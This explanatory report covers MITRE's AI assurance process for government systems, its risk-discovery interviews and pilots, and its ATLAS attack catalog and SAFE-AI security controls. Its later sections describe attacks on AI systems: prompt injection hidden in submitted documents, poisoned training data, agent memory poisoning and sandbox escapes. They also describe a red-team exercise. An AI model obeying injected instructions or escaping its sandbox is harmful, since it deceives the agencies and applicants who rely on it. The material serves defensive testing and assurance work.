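# MITRE's AI assurance process for government and mission-critical systems

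## MITRE's role in government and what it means by AI assurance

MITRE is a non-profit company that does research and engineering for the US government. In June 2024 five of its staff published *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a repeatable process for finding, testing and managing the risks of systems that contain AI. The process is meant for uses where mistakes have serious consequences, such as health care, autonomous vehicles and access to government benefits. MITRE has since added an interview protocol for ranking risks and guidance on security controls, and it maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. As a non-profit company, MITRE cannot require any agency to use these.

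### Federally funded research and development centers

MITRE operates federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. A federal agency sponsors each center, and an outside university, non-profit or industrial firm runs it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, reserves this arrangement for long-term needs that neither an agency's own staff nor its ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The idea dates from the Second World War, and 12 agencies sponsored 41 centers as of February 2026, according to Gallo's (2026) Congressional Research Service report, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*.

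MITRE ran six federally funded research and development centers in 2024 and still does, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, sponsors the National Security Engineering Center. The Federal Aviation Administration sponsors a center for aviation, the Department of Homeland Security one for systems engineering, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for health. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service lead a group of agencies that sponsors the Center for Enterprise Modernization. The sixth center works on cybersecurity for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose risk frameworks MITRE's AI assurance process builds on.

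An FFRDC's sponsor may give it access that most contractors do not get, including to sensitive government data, suppliers' proprietary data, staff and facilities. In return, the regulation requires the FFRDC to work in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with private firms, and a MITRE fact sheet (2025) adds that FFRDCs cannot manufacture products. Contracts run for up to five years, and the sponsor reviews the center before renewing. MITRE announced that NIST had renewed its contract to run the cybersecurity center through 2029.

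All this suits assurance work, because whoever examines a vendor's model for an agency needs to see the vendor's data and should not be selling a rival product. But it does not remove all of MITRE's own interests. Gallo lists "mission creep" and competition with the private sector among the issues that FFRDCs raise for Congress, and Robbins and colleagues propose MITRE's own AI assurance laboratory as the template for a network of similar labs.

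MITRE can write guidance for an agency, but the agency has to make the rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) forbids agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions", which include deciding the content of regulations. An agency may generally hire a contractor to help develop a regulation or to evaluate another contractor's work. Similarly, when an agency buys an AI system, MITRE's engineers may help draft the requirements and give a technical opinion on the bids, but a federal official has to approve the requirements and accept or reject the product. Accordingly, *Future State of T&E of AI* (Pomales, 2022), a MITRE briefing for the Pentagon on testing AI, carries a notice that its views are MITRE's and not government policy.

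### What agencies had already, and what MITRE found missing

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. It sorts the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, security and privacy. It leaves organizations to choose the tests for each system.

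The NIST Risk Management Framework is older than the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and separate from it. Agencies follow its seven steps to secure their information systems. They prepare, categorize the system by the harm a breach could do, select security controls (safeguards) from a NIST catalog called SP 800-53, implement the controls, and assess them. A senior official then authorizes the system to operate, and the agency monitors it afterward.

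Test and evaluation is the planned testing an agency does to judge whether a system meets its requirements. Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers are still building the system. In operational testing, the system's real users work with it in realistic conditions. The practice is much older than its use on AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) begins with the Air Force's history of flight testing. In February 2025, the Pentagon's developmental testing office, which had sponsored the Pomales briefing, published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*.

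Robbins and colleagues call the NIST AI framework and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI useful catalysts. But they still saw a need for an engineering procedure, with steps that a team can carry out on one system for one mission and repeat on the next. For example, they point out that people may understand the general risks of a general-purpose model and still not know its risks in a particular mission.

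In January 2026, outside researchers similarly complained that few existing assurance resources run from end to end, give guidance people can act on, or come with evidence that they work in practice. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents the prototype process they developed in response. Their complaint supports MITRE's diagnosis, and it shows that they still saw a gap a year and a half after MITRE published its process.

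MITRE set out its approach to AI assurance in several documents. The Pomales briefing, from September 2022, projects how the Pentagon's testing would have to change to handle a "tidal wave" of AI. The process paper came out in June 2024, and a shorter version, MITRE's *A Repeatable Process for Assuring AI-enabled Systems* (2024), followed a month later. In 2025, MITRE posted two tools for discovering risks. According to its page for Jeff Stanley, it posted the interview protocol, which Ward, Stanley and colleagues describe in *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)*, on April 29 and a catalog of 66 assurance needs, MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, on May 8. Work on both had begun earlier, since the landscape has a 2024 copyright and refers to a 2023 version of the protocol. *SAFE-AI*, by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), added guidance on choosing and checking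 security controls in April 2025. That spring, Jin and Kapusta (2025) also proposed an assurance framework for the Department of Defense. Kapusta had worked on the process paper.

### The definition

Robbins and colleagues define AI assurance as a process for "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout the life of an AI-enabled system, so that the system operates effectively and benefits its stakeholders. An AI-enabled system is one with at least one component that uses AI, and the term also covers the system's users, data and surroundings.

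Much of this comes from ordinary safety work. The paper draws on international standards for medical devices, machinery and electronic safety systems, under which engineers list the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and reduce the risks they cannot accept. These steps alone could miss a fault that hurts nobody. MITRE's assurance also covers whether the system does its job and meets its performance requirements, and it counts harms that only make the system less useful. In one of MITRE's pilot studies, on a hospital robot that measures vital signs, the team treated wasting people's time as something to prevent, because patients and clinicians had to accept the robot.

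The wider scope leaves assurance without a clear boundary. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that an AI assurance issue may be hard to distinguish from a conventional compliance issue, such as meeting Section 508, the federal requirement that electronic technology be accessible to people with disabilities. They advise stating the scope at the start. MITRE's web page *AI Assurance* now omits the word "effectively" from the definition, but there is no sign that MITRE has narrowed its meaning.

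MITRE's other distinctive claim, made by Robbins and colleagues, is that trying to assure AI "in a general sense," apart from a particular use, is neither particularly useful nor feasible. Consider a hypothetical agency that pays disability benefits and uses one language model both to help clerks search its policy manual and to pick out urgent claims for early review. A wrong answer about policy wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, since the clerk can check the manual, but a wrong answer about urgency can leave a very sick applicant waiting for months without anyone noticing. The agency cannot determine which errors are tolerable from a test score for the model alone. The score may not even predict the errors, because an AI component interacts with the rest of the system and its data, and the combination can behave in ways that the component alone never did.

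More than 150 people from over 20 agencies attended a MITRE summit in June 2024. MITRE's *AI Assurance – Challenges, Maturity, and Paths Forward* (2024) reports that speakers also generally agreed that agencies should assure uses of AI, not just models. MITRE invited the guests and wrote the summary, so this is weak evidence of opinion across the government, but it does show that some people who run or certify such systems shared the view.

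Testing models on their own is still useful, because a weakness in a popular model will turn up in many systems and it would be wasteful for each agency to rediscover it. Robbins and colleagues therefore ask those running each investigation to share whatever others can reuse. The amount of work is a harder problem. If each use needs its own investigation, an agency with hundreds of uses needs hundreds of investigations. Speakers at the summit wanted the effort to match the risk of the use, but that requires an agreed way to grade how consequential a system is and how much assurance each grade needs. The process paper lists standards for this among the things the field still needs.

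### The assurance plan

The process has four steps, from discovering needs to managing risks, and the team records everything it learns in one document, the assurance plan. The plan describes how the system is assured and prescribes what people must do to keep it assured. Robbins and colleagues want the team to start the plan during development if possible and update it throughout the system's life. It is written for the people who decide whether to build, buy, field or keep using the system. A stakeholder with stricter requirements may still reject the system because the residual risk (the risk left after mitigation) is too high.

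The plan has thirteen components. Four cover process management (PM), three system characterization (SC) and six life cycle assurance implementation (LA).

| Component | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PM1 | The process as tailored to this system, with a list of activities | Shows the team what work it has to do |
| PM2 | Resources and timelines for each activity, including review and approval | Lets managers budget and schedule the work |
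| PM3 | The parties who carry out each activity and who approve the outcome | Makes particular people answerable |
| PM4 | The organization's AI policies and what they imply for this mission | Keeps the work in line with existing policy |
| SC1 | The mission problem, the proposed system, its expected uses and their effects | Fixes the use for which the assurance holds |
| SC2 | The needs and requirements under assurance, with reasons | Gives testers something to test against |
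| SC3 | An assessment of hazards and risks | Lets decision makers rank the risks and judge what remains |
| LA1 | Protocols for recording and sharing assurance information | Passes on what earlier staff learned |
| LA2 | Configuration management: the correct versions of components and settings | Keeps the system in use the same as the system tested |
| LA3 | Change management: checks that go with a change, and changes that call for repeating the process | Stops an update from undoing the assurance |
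| LA4 | Issue management: how reports arrive, who handles them and by when | Turns incident reports into repairs |
| LA5 | Monitoring: how, and by whom | Catches problems that appear in operation |
| LA6 | Verification and validation: tests of the requirements and of the risks' impact and likelihood | Establishes the level of assurance achieved |

For the middle group, Robbins and colleagues say that the requirements in SC2 must be testable and that the parts of each risk in SC3, such as its harm and its likelihood, should be. In the benefits agency example, testers could check a requirement that the system miss no more than one urgent claim in 1,000, but not a requirement that "the system shall be reliable". They could also use the figure to work out how many claims to test. If the true miss rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent urgent claims would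 be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops to 5 percent at about 3,000 claims. So the testers need roughly 3,000 urgent claims in a row without a miss before they can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the system meets the requirement. The claims also have to resemble those the system will handle in service.

The same goes for risks, because a team has to estimate a risk again after applying a mitigation. If the team couldn't measure the likelihood before, it can't show that the mitigation lowered it. But Robbins and colleagues found in their pilots that some concerns don't link to a metric or method that a general knowledge base is likely to hold. In one pilot, the problem was that the design had poorly captured the knowledge of people in the field. The paper doesn't set aside a place in the plan for important concerns that nobody knows how to test.

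### Who does what when an agency buys a system

Robbins and colleagues illustrate the division of labor with a government program office, which is responsible for acquiring and fielding a system. The office starts from its operational requirements, and if the solution that meets them includes AI, it should require an assurance plan. Robbins and colleagues make the office responsible for creating the plan, in coordination with any vendors, but in their table of roles, the developers write it during development. The two are consistent if the developers do most of the drafting and the office is accountable for the result, but an agency would benefit from settling this in PM3.

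The developers, who may be government staff or a contractor, work with the users and testers to discover risks, rank them and devise mitigations, which they record in the plan. Users contribute their knowledge of the job, take part in trials with the system and report incidents once it is in service. The program office chooses the testers, who run developmental and operational tests independently and judge the risks and mitigations in the plan. Some mitigations will not involve software. For example, the benefits agency might forbid staff to deny a claim based on the system's output alone.

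The regulator then decides whether to authorize deployment, using standards that the plan should already reflect. After deployment, monitors watch for the risks identified in the plan, such as drift in the model's behavior or use outside its intended purpose, and report to the program office and the regulator. Robbins and colleagues warn that the office may have to write this monitoring into a contract explicitly. If the office pays only for delivery of the software, there could be nobody to carry out the monitoring protocol.

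Regulators have more to do in the paper's second example, where a drone manufacturer seeks certification for flight software that uses AI. Established guidelines cover conventional aviation software, but the AI components need new ones, so regulators have to work with industry and standards bodies to identify the missing rules before they can certify the software.

The stakeholder ultimately accountable for assurance, whom the paper calls the "owner", can change over the system's life. Robbins and colleagues ask each organization to draw up its own version of the roles and give no fixed order in which ownership passes. They expect every stakeholder to keep contributing, whoever the owner is.

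## Carrying out the four steps of the assurance process

Robbins and colleagues say a team should finish all four steps before the system goes into use and repeat them until the system reaches the level of assurance it needs. Each step adds to the assurance plan.

| Step | Inputs | Work | Output in the plan | What sends the team back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discover assurance needs | The mission problem, the proposed system, the organization's AI policies, known problems of similar systems | Break down the intended use and look for needs, foreseeable misuse and trade-offs | Process management (PM1–4), system description and requirements (SC1–2) | This is the first step, and later steps return here when they turn up a new need |
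| 2. Characterize and prioritize risks | The list of needs, details of the design | Estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, then rank the risks | A first version of the risk assessment (SC3) | The stakeholder reviews the ranking and names a need that the team missed |
| 3. Evaluate risks | The ranked risks, a prototype or working system | Test | The completed risk assessment (SC3) | The tests reveal a new risk or leave the assessment incomplete |
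| 4. Manage risks | The tested risks, the acceptable level of risk | Choose and apply mitigations, then test again | The life cycle protocols (LA1–6), the residual risk (SC3) | The residual risk is too high, or the system or its surroundings change later |

MITRE carries out these steps for clients in its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab. The lab opened in March 2024, and a health care assurance lab at UMass was built on the same blueprint (MITRE, 2024). The lab uses its interview protocol, the Risk Discovery Protocol, for the first two steps. Ward and colleagues wrote out the questions word for word so that people outside the lab could use the protocol too.

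### Discovering needs by interview

The lab interviews a "stakeholder", the client who came to it with concerns about an AI project. Its sample invitation proposes two sessions of two to three hours on separate days. The stakeholder answers written questions beforehand, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. The interview has four phases. The first three (understand, identify and discover) belong to step one of the process, and the fourth (prioritize) belongs to step two.

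In the understand phase, the stakeholder explains what problem the system should solve, how it works, what type of algorithm it uses, how mature it is, where people take part, and what should happen if everything goes well. The interviewer repeats the main answers back to check them. At the hypothetical benefits agency, the interviewer might learn that clerks give early review only to the claims the model flags, so nobody would notice an urgent claim it missed.

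In the identify phase, the interviewer asks what already worries the stakeholder and why. The interviewer sorts the reasons into seven kinds: direct observation, a lesson from an incident, inference, policy, an order from leadership, tradition, and other people's research. This helps later because a concern based on an observed failure has better support than one based on tradition. The interviewer also asks which concerns the project has already resolved, since resolved concerns may return, and what could go wrong as more people use the system.

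In the discover phase, the interviewer looks for needs that the stakeholder hasn't thought of. The interviewer first matches the stated concerns to a standard list of needs, the AI Assurance Landscape, then presents up to three similar past cases, and finally goes through the rest of the list category by category. When Ward and colleagues wrote the protocol, they described the repository of past cases as a future effort. Until it holds more than 25 cases, the lab's staff have to find similar ones by skimming or by matching simple categories.

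### The AI Assurance Landscape

The landscape sorts specific needs into 11 categories: integrity-enabled (meeting technical and scientific standards), effective, secure, governable, safe, accountable, private, interpretable, equitable, human-empowered (using people's abilities and serving their goals) and civil (in keeping with social norms and the public good). For example, "explainable" is a specific need under "interpretable".

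MITRE compiled the list because terms and their meanings varied across existing frameworks. For example, a 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues puts safety and security under one heading, while the NIST AI framework pairs security with resilience and treats safety separately. MITRE's team found about 50 documents in 2023 and drew its concepts from the ten most comprehensive, starting with those two. It separated combined ideas, merged duplicates and defined each concept. Then it sampled the remaining documents until they led to no more changes.

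MITRE has published two different counts of the specific needs. The landscape document and its web page both give 66, but a note in the protocol's report template gives 71. The protocol's glossary has 66 entries, but it lists a need once for each category it belongs to ("transparent" appears seven times). Counting each name only once gives about 50, so the repeats don't account for the 71. Neither document explains that figure, which may be left over from an earlier draft.

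### Scoring and ranking the risks

In the prioritize phase, a stakeholder with ten or more needs first cuts the list to about six. For each remaining need, the interviewer asks for the worst credible impact of failing to meet it. The stakeholder rates how severe and how likely that impact is, and gives a reason for each rating. The stakeholder chooses one of two likelihood scales and uses it throughout.

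| Rating | Severity of the impact | Likelihood per year | Likelihood per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic impacts | More than 100 times | Once per use |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 10 to 100 times | Between once per use and once in 10 uses |
| Moderate | Serious | 1 to 10 times | Once in 10 to once in 100 uses |
| Low | Limited | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years | Once in 100 to once in 1,000 uses |
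| Very low | Negligible | Less than once in 10 years | Less than once in 1,000 uses |

The interviewer then looks up the two ratings in a risk matrix, a grid that gives a level of risk for each combination. Ward and colleagues attribute their matrix to a table in NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, a guide to assessing risks. The stakeholder also states what level of risk would be acceptable for each need.

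In the protocol's example about explainability, the stakeholder rates the likelihood as low and the severity as very high, which is a moderate risk on the matrix. On the yearly scale, these ratings would mean that something catastrophic happens less than once a year but more than once a decade because users can't tell why the system made a recommendation. The stakeholder would accept only a low risk.

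The template for the final report turns these levels into numbers. Its scale has nine points, including in-between levels such as "low to moderate", with low at 3 and moderate at 5. The risk is therefore 5 − 3 = 2 points too high. Ward and colleagues suggest ordering the needs by this gap, then letting the stakeholder rearrange them, so a moderate risk that exceeds its limit can come before a high risk that the stakeholder is willing to accept.

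The stakeholder then considers how the ratings would change once the system is in regular use. For instance, a prototype the benefits agency tests on old claims can't delay anybody's payment, but the deployed system can. The lab puts both rankings and its recommendations in a report and asks the stakeholder to check it.

### How far to trust the scores

A stakeholder assigns the ratings by judgment, and that person may well be responsible for the project. NIST warns that experts can give significantly different qualitative ratings unless each value has a clear definition or good examples. It adds that written reasons and fixed tables make the results more repeatable, and the protocol uses both. The likelihood scales also have numbers, but the severity scale has only words such as "serious" and "severe", so two people at the benefits agency could easily disagree about how to rate a three-month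 delay for a sick applicant.

The choice of likelihood scale can greatly change the rating. Suppose the agency's model handles 50,000 claims a year and causes a harmful delay once in every 2,500. Those 20 delays a year are a high likelihood on the yearly scale but a very low one on the per-use scale. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that risk levels can't be compared between stakeholders who used different scales, although they expect the order of priorities to be similar. An agency that wants to compare its systems should therefore use one scale for all of them.

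Risk matrices also have problems. A harm that happens 11 times a year gets the same likelihood rating as one that happens 99 times. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects cases where matrices rank risks illogically, including a fuel leak example in which a US military standard ranks the smaller risk higher. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains a finding by Cox, a critic of risk matrices, that a matrix can do worse than random ranking if likelihood falls as impact rises. MITRE's protocol may have this problem because it uses the worst credible impact, and the worst outcomes tend to be rare. Subtracting the tolerance from the risk is also questionable because the levels show only an order, so the step from 3 to 5 may not mean as much as the step from 7 to 9.

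The best reply is that the scores are used only to decide what to test. Robbins and colleagues use the estimates to choose how, and how thoroughly, to evaluate each risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* similarly describes the matrix as a possible screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. Testing will correct a score that is too high, but the team may never test a risk with too low a score, or a need that the stakeholder dropped when shortening the list to six. A team could partly protect itself by also testing a few low-ranked risks.

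### Evaluating the risks

In step three, the team tests the risks it has ranked. Robbins and colleagues list four kinds of testing, ranging from the AI component alone to the whole system in use. At the benefits agency, algorithm testing would mean running the model on old claims and counting the urgent ones it missed. Integration testing would check that medical records reach the model intact and that flagged claims reach the right clerk. In human-system testing, the team would watch whether clerks notice the model's mistakes or simply trust it. Operational testing would put the system in a working office with the usual workload and deadlines.

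The lab has a sandbox for applications built on large language models, where a team can measure how well an application retrieves documents and how often it makes things up. For human-system testing, the lab has two rooms equipped for observing people as they work with AI. Its web-based Human-Centered AI Test Harness records what users do on screen and collects their responses, so researchers can compare the same people under different conditions or compare separate groups. The lab also has a searchable knowledge base of metrics, datasets, methods and earlier investigations, and a guide to red teaming that covers simulated attacks.

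For early development, Robbins and colleagues recommend light investigations rather than full testing. Stakeholders try out a rough prototype, which can even be made of paper. Clerks at the benefits agency, for example, could look at a mock-up of the screen and say what they would do with each flag. This is enough to learn the main risks and whether the design needs to change, but it can't show that a failure is rare enough. The team needs a more thorough evaluation for that, once the prototype has matured and before the agency buys or deploys the system.

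### Managing what the tests find

The team can avoid, reduce, share or transfer each risk. Mitigations can include changing the software, limiting access to sensitive data and training staff. Robbins and colleagues ask for detailed implementation plans where the consequences are high, and for a way to recover if an incident happens anyway.

The team then evaluates the system again to find the residual risk. Suppose tests show that the agency's model misses four in every 1,000 urgent claims, and the requirement allows one. The agency adds a second check that searches the unflagged claims for terminal diagnoses. If the check catches three quarters of the misses, one in 1,000 remains and the system just meets the requirement. If it catches half, two remain, and the team has to find another mitigation or ask the decision makers to accept more risk. The new check may also flag claims that aren't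 urgent and slow down the ones that are, so the team has to measure the whole system's performance too.

After deployment, the team repeats the process whenever a change listed in the plan occurs. Robbins and colleagues let each team decide which changes to list. The benefits agency might list a new version of the language model, a new type of claim and a change in the eligibility rules.

### The hospital robot

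MITRE ran five pilot studies of the process. Robbins and colleagues describe one in detail, on a prototype robot that measures patients' vital signs. The robot gets its tasks from a clinician or a schedule. It drives to the patient's room, verifies who the patient is, measures the vital signs with a camera, without touching the patient, enters them in the medical record and returns to its starting point. MITRE bought the robot and wrote the software for navigation and measurement, so it was partly assessing its own work.

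The team began with the process management part of the plan and described the system while building it. The team judged many of the risks unimportant, but considered two hazards critical. If the robot misidentified a patient, the vital signs would go into somebody else's record, and patients could get the wrong treatment. If the robot got lost, which the team expected to happen often, it would delay care or waste time. Tests supported both judgments, so the team redesigned the robot.

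The team designed the software so that the robot would misidentify a patient only if several unlikely, independent failures happened together. The robot uses checks that hospitals already use, such as wristbands, names and dates of birth. If three independent checks each failed once in 100 times, all three would fail together only once in a million times. But the checks would not be independent if the robot took the name and date of birth from the wristband, because a patient wearing someone else's wristband could then defeat all three. To keep the robot from getting lost, the team added a separate positioning system, essentially an indoor GPS, to check the robot's own estimate of its location.

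The team then repeated the process and found 58 risks in the completed system. The new parts could fail in new ways, and the team planned for them to fail without causing harm. It tested the robot's software offline and in simulation, then tested the robot itself, including with human participants. Robbins and colleagues conclude that the risks were adequately controlled, although some components could still be improved. They don't give failure rates or the number of participants, so readers can't check that conclusion.

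The pilot also did not extend to regular use. The team designed the measures for the rest of the robot's life, including a plan to review and automatically test every change before installing it, but did not implement them. The pilot therefore shows that the process can find faults in a prototype and lead to a better design, but not whether a hospital could keep the robot safe through years of updates and staff turnover.

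### The other four pilots

The other pilots covered an AI-enabled microscope, a biometric system, a policy search tool and a system that recommends courses of action. The microscope, a commercial product, helps diagnose cancer by displaying an AI model's results over the view of the sample. MITRE's team wrote software that gave the images flaws that occur in real use, such as poor focus, uneven lighting and color distortion from the lens. The AI then had trouble identifying cells that might be cancerous. The team advised the company to refine the product before anyone used it in a clinic.

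MITRE's overview also describes an assessment of systems that check identity documents and faces, which is probably the biometric pilot. The team found that the systems didn't always capture usable images and might verify faces less accurately for some demographic groups. People might also trust the systems too much or hardly use them, because their expectations didn't match the systems' reliability. Falsified data could fool the document checks, and the team suggested looking documents up in an online database for high-security uses. Neither the overview nor the process paper gives separate findings for the policy search tool or the course-of-action recommender.

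Robbins and colleagues draw general lessons from the five pilots but don't say which pilot each came from. One fault can lead to several harms, and several faults can lead to the same harm, with different likelihoods. This makes mitigation harder, since fixing one cause may leave the others in place. They also found that a team can stop after any step and still have something useful. The report from step one, which describes the system and its main needs, was valuable to stakeholders by itself. The process required a lot of communication because stakeholders, developers and AI experts had different priorities and used different terms.

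## Preparing for attacks with ATLAS and SAFE-AI

Interviews with stakeholders can reveal many ways a system might fail by accident, but they may miss ways that somebody could attack it. A manager at the benefits agency knows about claims and clerks, but has probably never wondered whether an applicant could hide instructions to the language model in a medical letter. ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks, can help identify such threats, and SAFE-AI links the attacks to the security controls that federal agencies already use.

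### How ATLAS is organized

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its catalog of what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. MITRE (2023) describes the two as complementary. A team will often need both, because an attacker may have to break into the network before reaching the model.

A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. The same technique can serve several tactics. Prompt injection (giving a language model text that it follows as instructions) appears under four tactics in the copy of the matrix that Kressel and colleagues reprint. A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from working. A case study describes a real attack or a demonstration as a series of techniques. In one case MITRE cites, an attack on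 a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million.

MITRE's July 2026 data file, *ATLAS* (2026), lists 16 tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, and the other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" covers ways of reaching a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing its internals. "AI attack staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practice on. Attackers can do some of this offline, where defenders have little chance of stopping them.

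ATT&CK and ATLAS have started to diverge. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "defense evasion" tactic into "stealth" and "defense impairment" (*Updates*, 2026), but ATLAS still had the old tactic in July. A team that uses both has to match the old tactic to the new ones itself.

### Who contributes

The first version of the matrix dates from 2020. In spring 2021, Cardiff University, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined MITRE and Microsoft to release a second version under the name ATLAS, according to MITRE. Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. According to the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the website automatically checks an uploaded case study against a standard file format. This check can't verify that the attack happened.

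Victims may also be reluctant to publicize attacks. In 2023 MITRE said it was building on its experience with protected and anonymized reporting so that organizations could share incidents without exposing themselves.

Much of ATLAS's recent growth comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its members in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) thanks 16 contributors, all of them companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks. These companies see many attacks, but perhaps not the ones that a benefits agency should worry about most.

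### Evidence grades and growth

Since version 5.0.0, from September 2025, each technique has had a "maturity" grade. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three grades by the evidence behind them:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
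- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The grades depend on what people have documented. For example, MITRE grades searching journals and conference papers for details of a target's AI as only "feasible". Attackers very likely do this, since it takes little effort and is often legal, but reading a paper leaves little trace. A team that tested only "realized" techniques would miss some that are easy to carry out.

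ATLAS has grown quickly since the grades came in:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | about 101 | 57 |

The first two rows come from release notes by MITRE (2021) and MITRE, and the third from CyberDefenders. In about eight months, the number of techniques rose by half and the number of case studies by nearly three quarters. The added tactic is lateral movement, or spreading from one part of a system to others.

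These figures don't show how fast attacks are increasing, because MITRE and its partners also put more work into the catalog. Cunningham and Dotter report that Secure AI alone contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also helped MITRE move to monthly releases and produce its first "rapid response report" on a new incident.

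### Attacks on AI agents

Many of the new entries concern AI agents, which can use tools as well as produce text. MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. If the benefits agency let an agent update claims as well as flag them, an attacker who controlled the agent could change claims too.

MITRE developed the agent techniques in version 5.0.0 with the security company Zenity. Attackers may plant misleading information in an agent's memory, change its settings, find passwords in its configuration or use its own tools to send data out. An outside summary, *MITRE ATLAS*, lists additions from February 2026, including harmful tools that attackers publish for agents to pick up and escapes from an agent's sandbox into the computer that runs it.

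That month MITRE also investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The notice *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026) describes how MITRE matched patterns in the incidents to ATLAS techniques.

### Using ATLAS in a red-team exercise

A team can use ATLAS when it evaluates risks in step three of the assurance process. The team first picks the techniques that could apply to its system. The ATLAS data file marks whether each technique concerns predictive AI, generative AI, agents or ordinary enterprise systems, and the website can filter techniques by maturity. MITRE has also released an AI agent that answers questions about the catalog.

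The benefits agency's model reads documents that applicants submit, so prompt injection is relevant. Poisoned training data is also relevant if the agency trains the model on old claims. Attacks on cameras and other sensors aren't relevant, because the system has none. The team should record why it excluded a technique, since a later change, such as adding a camera to check applicants' identity, could make that technique relevant.

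Next, the team plans the exercise with the system's owner, agreeing on which techniques to try, what counts as success and when to stop. The team works on a copy of the system with invented claims. MITRE has some software for this, including add-ons released in 2023 that carry out ATLAS techniques in Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers. Secure AI has since produced guidance and initial scenarios for testing an organization's chatbots with prompt injection, and Cunningham and Dotter say the code is due for public release.

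Suppose the team submits 50 claims with hidden instructions, and 20 of them get an early review they don't deserve. The team tells the system's defenders which technique it used, where it got through and whether anybody noticed. The ATLAS names help because the AI developers and the security staff may otherwise use different words for the same attack.

After the defenders add a filter, the team tests again. The retest should include new wordings as well as the original 50 claims, since a filter may catch only the examples used to develop it. The team should also check that the filter doesn't delay honest claims. If three of the 50 still get through, the agency knows the filter helps, but not how many applicants will try to cheat.

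### What SAFE-AI adds

A red-team exercise can show that an attack works, but a federal agency also has to show that it has chosen and checked suitable security controls. Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI for the people who do this. They divide an AI-enabled system into four elements:

- **Environment:** the infrastructure, network, computing and storage.
- **AI platform:** the operating system, application software and AI software.
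- **AI model:** the program and algorithms that turn inputs into outputs.
- **AI data:** the data used to train and tune the model.

A risk has to be addressed in at least one element, and the same control may mean something different in each. For example, restricting access to the network won't stop an employee who already has permission to edit the training data. The elements also affect each other. Kressel and colleagues advise treating a model as sensitive if it changes after exposure to sensitive information, because someone might extract that information from it. The benefits agency therefore shouldn't train a model on real claims and then copy it to a less secure system for developers to experiment with.

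SAFE-AI extends three of the seven steps in the NIST Risk Management Framework and leaves the other four largely unchanged. It adds to four of the 18 tasks in NIST's prepare step by having the agency bring in AI specialists, reconsider how much AI risk it will tolerate, include AI threats in its organization-wide risk assessment and review the controls that its systems share.

In the select step, staff use a table of 40 threats. Each row describes the concern and lists the relevant controls for each system element, the residual risk and a related entry, usually from ATLAS. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls in SP 800-53 that AI may affect. Staff choose and adapt the ones their system needs and record them in its security plan. If the agency rents a model from a cloud provider, it also has to settle which parts of each control the provider will carry out.

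For the assess step, SAFE-AI has interview questions for each control, again divided by element. Most of the expected answers restate the question and leave a blank for the method. An assessor can use the questions to find out whether a system owner has a method, but needs AI expertise to judge it.

Parts of the table seem to come from work on a particular system. One row names Google's DocumentAI, a document-reading product, and another mentions forms that bypass "an IRS gatekeeper". Other agencies will have to adapt these rows to their own work.

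### NIST's own overlays

Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI partly because NIST had not revised its control catalog, SP 800-53, for AI. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays, which adapt the catalog's controls to particular kinds of system. It aimed to publish the first draft for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, for discussion at a workshop. As of October 20, 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), listed the concept paper and this outline but no finished overlay. NIST had renamed the project because of an executive order directing agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

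NIST plans five overlays covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. These should eventually give agencies more authoritative guidance than MITRE can, but SAFE-AI is useful until they are finished.

### Following one threat: poisoned training data

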